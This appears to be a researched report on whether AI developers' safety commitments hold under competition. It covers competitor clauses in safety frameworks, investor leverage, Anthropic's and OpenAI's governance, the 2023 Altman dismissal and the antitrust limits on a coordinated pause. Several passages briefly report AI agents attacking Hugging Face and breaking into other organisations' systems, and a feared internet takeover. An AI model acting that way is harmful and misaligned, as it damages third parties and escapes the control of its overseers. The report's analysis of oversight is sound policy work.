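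Bing is the only well-documented case in which an investor released a developer's frontier model to the public before the developer did. Microsoft was able to release the model five weeks before OpenAI because it had a licence to it and a product to put it in. A shareholder with neither would have had to persuade OpenAI to launch early.

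## Do safety commitments hold when a rival is ahead?

A developer under pressure to release quickly may already have promised to test and protect its models first. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which tests and safeguards they require before training or releasing a more capable model. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards in response to another developer's actions.

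OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had a similar rule until February 2026. It now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances, and a single careless rival can prevent those circumstances.

### What each framework allows

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

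Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated May 14, 2025, required the company to withdraw a model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if even temporary measures could not protect the model well enough. It also required Anthropic to pause training on any model at least as capable until that model's security met the required standard. A footnote allowed an exception based on rivals' actions.

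Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the general duty to pause. The table compares the three versions.

| Framework | What the rival has done | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk |
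| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Passed a danger threshold, or come close to it, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Caught up with Anthropic without strong safeguards | Go ahead without a delay | None specific to this case |

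OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, when its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", so if a rival's unprotected model is already in use, it could conclude that OpenAI's own model adds little danger. The conditions in the framework's competitor clause do not apply to this judgement.

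Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its closest competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. When a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

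Both promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. In February 2026 this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. For less capable models, Anthropic has plans that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of Claude for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following five months. By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the company had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which it described as mostly a clarification. The wording allows Anthropic to stop, as it did with part of its training in August, but does not require it to.

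In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that it might adopt them only if other developers adopted similar ones. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version in September 2025, with more categories of risk and a different method of assessing them.

Meta took rivals into account in the thresholds themselves. Its February 2025 framework based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model might no longer cross the threshold. Meta could then release it without invoking any exception.

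### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic said version 3.0 responded to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

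The claim that one developer does little to reduce risk by stopping alone is most convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so a second unprotected model adds little danger. The claim is weaker for accidents, because each developer can cause its own. If a careless rival had a 10 percent chance of losing control of a system, a second developer with an independent 10 percent chance would raise the chance of at least one such accident to 19 percent.

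OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case. Anthropic was less careful in its old footnote, where it assumed that it would add little to the risk.

Gan's race model also suggests that one developer's restraint can help, although that developer gives up almost all chance of winning. The model leaves out the influence that Anthropic says it would lose by falling behind. A developer that falls behind can no longer study the most capable AI models firsthand, and governments may pay less attention to its advice.

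This argument about influence is plausible but hard to test, and it suits a company that earns money by continuing development. A developer could also use it to justify almost any risk as long as a rival was taking a larger one.

People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about how much it changed. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* charges that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

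The footnote in version 2.2 supports the insider's account, but the change was still large. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless a rival's behaviour created a serious risk for the world, while the new one requires it to stop only if it has a significant lead or all its closest competitors are careful. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the general promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

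### Can the least careful developer set the standard?

Competitor clauses can undermine each other if every developer has one. Suppose three developers have strong safeguards and one of them releases a dangerous model with almost none. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other two could lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the careless developer's. If that developer later removed its remaining safeguards, the other two could lower theirs again.

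OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline. The company must announce that it is lowering its safeguards and share information showing that they are still better than its rival's, which gives customers and governments a chance to object. It must also judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, at a time when stricter safeguards could cost it sales.

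Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is more fragile, because it applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model is careful. If even one of four such competitors is not, the promise does not apply.

Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead may not apply for long either, since a lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts only weeks. Anthropic's lead could end even sooner, because the index covers only published models, whereas Anthropic would also consider models that a rival was about to finish.

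Strategic investment makes both situations less likely. Amazon and Microsoft help more than one developer stay near the frontier, which makes it more likely that Anthropic has a close competitor. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each additional developer before it has to match the others.

Even careful developers may fail to restrain each other if neither can see what the other is doing. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would each wait if they knew the other had strong safeguards. Without good evidence, each could conclude that the other lacked them, and both would go ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

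Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. In some cases it asks outside reviewers to comment publicly. These reports can show outsiders that Anthropic is taking a risk, but they don't prevent it.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

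Anthropic took a similar position in its October 2026 prospectus. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down alone, because it thinks further limits would be useless unless the whole industry adopted them. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had already reported that Anthropic saw possible benefits in a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

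A company selling shares has reason to reassure investors that it won't voluntarily give up sales. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. But a company can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors, so the statement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic does not plan a long pause on its own, even if it would stop for a few weeks after an incident.

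According to thezvi's summary of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

That goal is close to the threshold at which the promises to delay begin to apply. Under the July version of the policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic could therefore have to consider a delay just as it reached the ability it tells investors it needs to compete.

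Anthropic also decides how to define and apply the threshold. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Its reasoning is that other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI, so that progress never accelerated. This definition is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it also means that Anthropic could hand much of its research to AI without triggering either promise.

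### Would customers reward a safer developer?

The opposing idea is a race to the top, in which developers compete to be safer because safety brings them business. A bank that lets an AI system read its files will prefer one that does not leak them. An insurer could charge less to a company that uses a well-tested model. A government could legally require one developer's safety practice, so competitors would have to bear the same cost.

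Anthropic still relies partly on this idea. It wants to promote its recommendations for the industry through "example-setting" as well as research and lobbying. Its promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard would also help good practices spread if other developers made the same promise.

Customers will pay for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves and can tell which product is safer. Both conditions can hold for a product that leaks their files. They are less likely to hold for a model that helps a stranger build a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers. Insurers also have a limited incentive to prevent catastrophes, because they bear losses only up to the limits of their policies. Competition can therefore improve everyday reliability and security while doing much less to reduce catastrophic risk.

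Whether a safety commitment holds also depends on how much the safeguard costs. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that increase applied to all of a developer's work, the same chips could do about a sixth less of it. A rival without such monitoring could run more experiments or charge lower prices. Regulation that required both companies to monitor their models would remove that advantage.

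### Practices that spread from one developer to others

Safety frameworks are the best example of one developer's practice spreading to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the California and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

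This supports the claim that one company's example can change an industry, but it is weak evidence that customers caused the change. Many developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish a framework, so governments may have done more than customers to spread the practice.

Developers also copied mainly the form of the commitment. A developer can adopt the idea of danger thresholds but choose higher thresholds or weaker responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's version "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic also had exceptions to their commitments for when rivals were careless, so such exceptions can become as common as the commitments.

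In the independent *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, the grades of the three top-scoring developers moved slightly closer together between July and December 2025. Anthropic received a C+ both times, while OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C- to C. xAI and Meta stayed at around D. No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

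The grades are consistent with a race to the top among three developers, but not across the whole industry. They also depend partly on what companies disclose, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing more about the same safeguards. The low marks for loss of control are what one would expect if customers reward the kinds of safety that protect them.

OpenAI's public statements suggest that it did not loosen its own rules after Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, as it might have if the least careful developer set the standard. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework while applying stronger monitoring and tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

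By then, OpenAI had experienced the breach of Hugging Face's systems and concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It said the new measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable. Its own incidents and test results therefore explain the change better than competition for customers. The final text is harder to predict. No new framework appeared among the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between October 7 and November 9, and a rewrite could still change the competitor clause.

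Pledges to accept embedded evaluators spread much faster than the frameworks had. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer and can examine its models before release. In a September 12, 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them and proposed joint limits on the pace of development. Within a week, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too, according to the news agency ANI.

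The speed suggests that a developer's example can put pressure on its closest rival. But a developer that makes a pledge has to do little until the evaluators arrive, and both companies were facing criticism because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Accepting evaluators also does not require a developer to give up its competitive position. Anthropic was willing to accept them alone, but it made its support for slower development depend on the rest of the industry.

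Outside evaluators could still make the existing promises more useful. Anthropic has to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence of them, and an outside expert with access to OpenAI's models would be a better source than OpenAI's own publications. The evaluators would need permission to publish at least their main conclusions or share them with Anthropic.

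## Can an investor change a developer's decision about safety?

A developer's executives and directors decide whether to hold back a model, even when outside evaluators warn that it is dangerous. An investor can influence that decision through formal control (votes, board seats and vetoes) or through leverage, the ability to withhold something the developer needs, such as compute, access to customers or the next round of funding. Offering jobs to the developer's staff also gives an investor leverage, because the developer cannot train its next model if its researchers leave.

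Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little formal control over OpenAI and Anthropic, although some of these investors have had contractual rights to be consulted. If they affect decisions about safety, they probably do so through their bargaining power.

### Who controls Anthropic?

For its stock market listing, Anthropic adopted five classes of shares, which separate ownership of the company's value from control over its decisions.

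| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
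| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and electing the directors the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic can sell more Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent.

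The founders' control is therefore much larger than their financial stake. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reports that each founder had about 232 to 245 million Class A shares. Together, they so owned slightly less of the company than Google, which has 1.77 billion Class N shares and no vote. If Google sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares with votes, but the founders would still hold a majority of the votes.

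The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust does not set strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

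The trust also has to fill its seats to hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing, the trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one of its seats vacant. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive. The prospectus entitles the trust to a majority of "authorized" board members, so a vacancy could again leave it without a majority of the directors actually serving.

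In October, the members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trust had elected both to the board. In thezvi's view, the trust still looks like a good governance body, but not one set up for AI safety.

### Who can overrule the trust?

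In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described a safeguard for stockholders that would let a sufficiently large majority of them act against the trustees. The required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

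As of October 2026, Anthropic's charter, its main public governing document, contained no rule that let other shareholders overrule the trust, and converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops concluded that the shareholders' power to overrule the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

According to thezvi's reading of the late October prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and employees' voting power on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged shares may be less tempted to put the share price before safety, but they might still disagree with the trustees about what is safe.

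These rules protect the trust better from Amazon and Google than from Anthropic's leaders. If only Class F and Class E votes count, the two investors can neither remove the trust nor block its removal. If the trust's directors wanted to stop a release that the founders and most of the pledging employees supported, those founders and employees could threaten to overrule the trust, although doing so in public would damage Anthropic's claim to independent oversight.

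Control could change as founders leave. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Class F votes generally follow those of Class A shareholders if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on a vote. Once most founders have left and their special share has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

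Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic warns investors that this duty may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The status makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over a cautious decision, but it does little to prevent a reckless one, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

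### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the foundation's after that month's restructuring, but it did not give Microsoft the right to choose the board.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Under a condition OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety or security. On paper, this is stricter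 than Anthropic's duty to balance its mission and shareholders' returns.

The main weakness of the foundation's oversight is that most of the people overseeing OpenAI also sit on the company's board. When the new structure began, every company director was also a director of the foundation. Unlike Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, the foundation also holds its wealth largely in OpenAI shares, so a costly delay would leave it with less money for charity.

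Investors helped bring about this structure. SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion in early 2025, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, it said the nonprofit would stay in charge. Public officials preserved the nonprofit's power over the board, though investors did obtain ordinary shares without the old limits on their profits.

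OpenAI's next large fundraising could reopen its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would expect OpenAI to ask them to change the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which removes the immediate reason to ask.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete formal control of the company, and its investors had no vote. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the sixth director, resigned the same day.

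Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused and appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Satya Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft, and more than 700 soon had. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI.

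The employees also had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and shares in a company without researchers would have been worth little. Money was probably not their only motive, since many employees trusted Altman and the board had given them almost no explanation.

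Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained. Those directors could have kept control of the company, but they gave way because hardly anyone would have been left to run it.

Microsoft's offer made the researchers' threat to leave believable, because with Microsoft's chips and its licence to OpenAI's technology they could have continued much of their work. Microsoft made a similar move with Inflection four months later. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute, and Nadella said during the crisis that he remained committed to the partnership.

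### Was the dismissal about safety?

The directors' reasons are still disputed. Shear wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale completed an investigation for the new board in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that trust had broken down and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full investigation.

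In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Before the dismissal, Altman had criticised Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

These accounts are partly compatible. The board may have acted because it no longer believed what Altman told it, without objecting to any particular model. But a board that cannot trust its information about safety tests cannot supervise them, so honesty and safety are harder to separate than WilmerHale's conclusion suggests.

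The crisis is strong evidence that an investor without votes can help defeat a board. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because Microsoft did not overturn a decision to delay a model. But Microsoft would have had the same leverage if the board had dismissed Altman for releasing a model too early.

OpenAI's present safety committee can delay a release, which is less drastic than the 2023 board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive, and Altman himself might accept a delay. If the foundation tried to replace the company's leaders, it could face the same threat of mass departures that the board faced in 2023.

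### The observer seat and Musk's lawsuit

After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. An observer can attend meetings and hear directors' plans, which would have given Microsoft more warning of another dismissal. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, writing to OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress.

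Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, which is plausibly another reason Microsoft left. Microsoft also lost little by leaving, because OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead, and Microsoft still supplied most of OpenAI's compute.

More evidence about the crisis came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who claimed that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the organization's charitable purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. In pretrial testimony, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati,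 then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also testified that, after the dismissal, the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

The memo supports the view that the directors removed Altman mainly over concerns about his honesty and management. Messages from the case show that Altman discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board with Nadella and other Microsoft executives before he returned. Microsoft could not appoint directors, but it had a chance to comment on the candidates.

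Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. He also declared that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

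That threat put Anthropic's investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft in a difficult position. All three sell services to the American military, and a broad ban could have forced them to choose between the defence department and one of their largest cloud customers.

Reuters reported in March that some investors were pressing for a less hostile relationship with the government, and that Dario Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Investors could want a settlement without wanting Anthropic to abandon its restrictions, and there is no public evidence that Amazon asked it to do so. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court and urged a judge to suspend the sanction. The three cloud companies also kept offering Claude to customers for non-defence work.

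Amazon and Google both made their large new investments in Anthropic in April, during the dispute, so they did not withhold money either. A federal court in northern California ruled on August 27 that the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Vedomosti reports that Anthropic still listed the conflict as a risk in its October prospectus.

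Anthropic therefore kept a costly restriction without losing its main backers. But the investors also had commercial reasons to help. They wanted to keep selling Claude, and a government that could punish one supplier for its terms of use might do the same to them. The dispute does not show how Amazon would react if Anthropic held back a model that Amazon's own customers wanted.

### Do large investors favour caution?

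A large investor has more to lose from a disaster than a small startup does. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $214 billion at the first-day trading price, based on figures in Asianet Newsable. If a careless launch added one percentage point to the chance of losing the whole stake, Amazon's expected loss would rise by about $2.1 billion. Amazon would also risk its reputation with cloud customers and might face stricter regulation of its own models.

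Legal liability adds less to this incentive than one might expect, because shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested. If Anthropic caused more damage than it could pay for, Amazon would not have to cover the rest merely because it owned shares.

An investor can face a legal claim over its own conduct, for example as a distributor or as a participant in safety reviews. In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the son's conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleged that Microsoft had approved the release of GPT-4o even though it knew OpenAI had shortened the safety tests. A claim like this can give an investor a reason to insist on better tests, but also a reason to stay out of safety decisions so that nobody can hold it responsible for them.

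There is little evidence that investors have made developers more careful. Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI could have restrained both companies, but Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's review. Microsoft also limited Bing's conversations only after launching it.

An investor that cared strongly about catastrophic risk could make part of its investment conditional on an outside safety test. The reported conditions on the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic concern capacity, revenue, other commercial targets and corporate structure, and none is known to require a safety test.

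## Can rival developers lawfully agree to slow down?

An investor that insisted on a safety test could slow the developer it finances, but that developer's rivals could carry on. Developers could slow down together by agreeing on a joint limit. American antitrust law may forbid this, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting what customers can buy.

### Amodei's proposal

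*Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper that predates the events of 2026, describes several forms a coordinated pause could take. Developers could promise each other to pause under certain conditions, or have one auditor test all their models and pause together if any failed. Alternatively, the law could require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities and pause if it found them. The paper names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) gave the same warning in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

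Dario Amodei made a fuller proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at his 6-to-12-month forecast.

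The proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Developers could agree to limits on the compute used for training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm also suggests agreeing on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it.

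According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, agreements between governments could range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One option is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei compared such a limit to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible.

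Amodei recognised that the talks among developers could break antitrust law. He wanted the American government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). However, Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says those conversations concerned joint limits on the pace of development, which is much broader than sharing test results. A waiver that covered only the talks might also leave the resulting agreement open to challenge.

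### Who supported it?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed some version of the proposal within hours. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to accept outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

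Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That reason is weaker when an accident harms people who are not customers.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the request for an exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected that a framework without China could not be global, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

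### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that slows down on its own has made no agreement. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Anthropic needed no antitrust waiver for this delay, which is a partial exception to its position that it will not slow down alone.

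Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning they are illegal whatever their actual effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction. If the slowdown's only purpose was to restrict production, a safety argument would probably not make it lawful.

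Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Developers would much prefer this, but a court might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. A developer that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

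According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output. A serious accident could frighten customers away or lead governments to shut down AI services, so preventing it might leave customers with more AI in the long run. This argument would fit the rule of reason better than a general appeal to safety. But the developers would have to show that their particular limit made an accident less likely, and much of their evidence would be forecasts.

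### Cooperation that the law allows

Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction can be lawful if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's unreleased models for a newly discovered flaw. They might be allowed to agree that neither will release its tested model until the results are in, because an early release would defeat the purpose of the test. An agreement to release only one model a year would go far beyond what the test required.

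John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers described their plan badly and could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. The description of an agreement can affect how a court classifies it, but a court would also look at what the agreement does. If the developers agreed on the delay first and added the protocols afterwards, the new description would not help them much.

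The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple damages. The act also protects organisations that set technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight calls the protection only partial.

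Sharing technical information about threats is safer still. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cyberattack information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, explains that the statement covered details such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. The table applies these rules to what AI developers might do.

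| What the developers do | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| One delays its own model without consulting the others | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They warn each other about an attack or a flaw | Usually lawful if they leave out business plans |
| They do safety research together | Rule of reason, with partial protection by statute |
| They hold back models during a joint test | Possibly lawful as an ancillary restraint |
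| They agree to cap training compute or space out releases | High risk, and perhaps illegal per se |

### The carmakers that agreed not to do better

Companies can break competition law without discussing prices. In one case, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. The joint work on technology could have been lawful, but agreeing on how clean their cars would be removed each company's incentive to offer a cleaner one.

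A joint limit on AI capabilities would also withhold a better product from customers. But AI developers would argue that a more capable model is also more dangerous, whereas the carmakers could have sold cleaner cars without endangering anyone.

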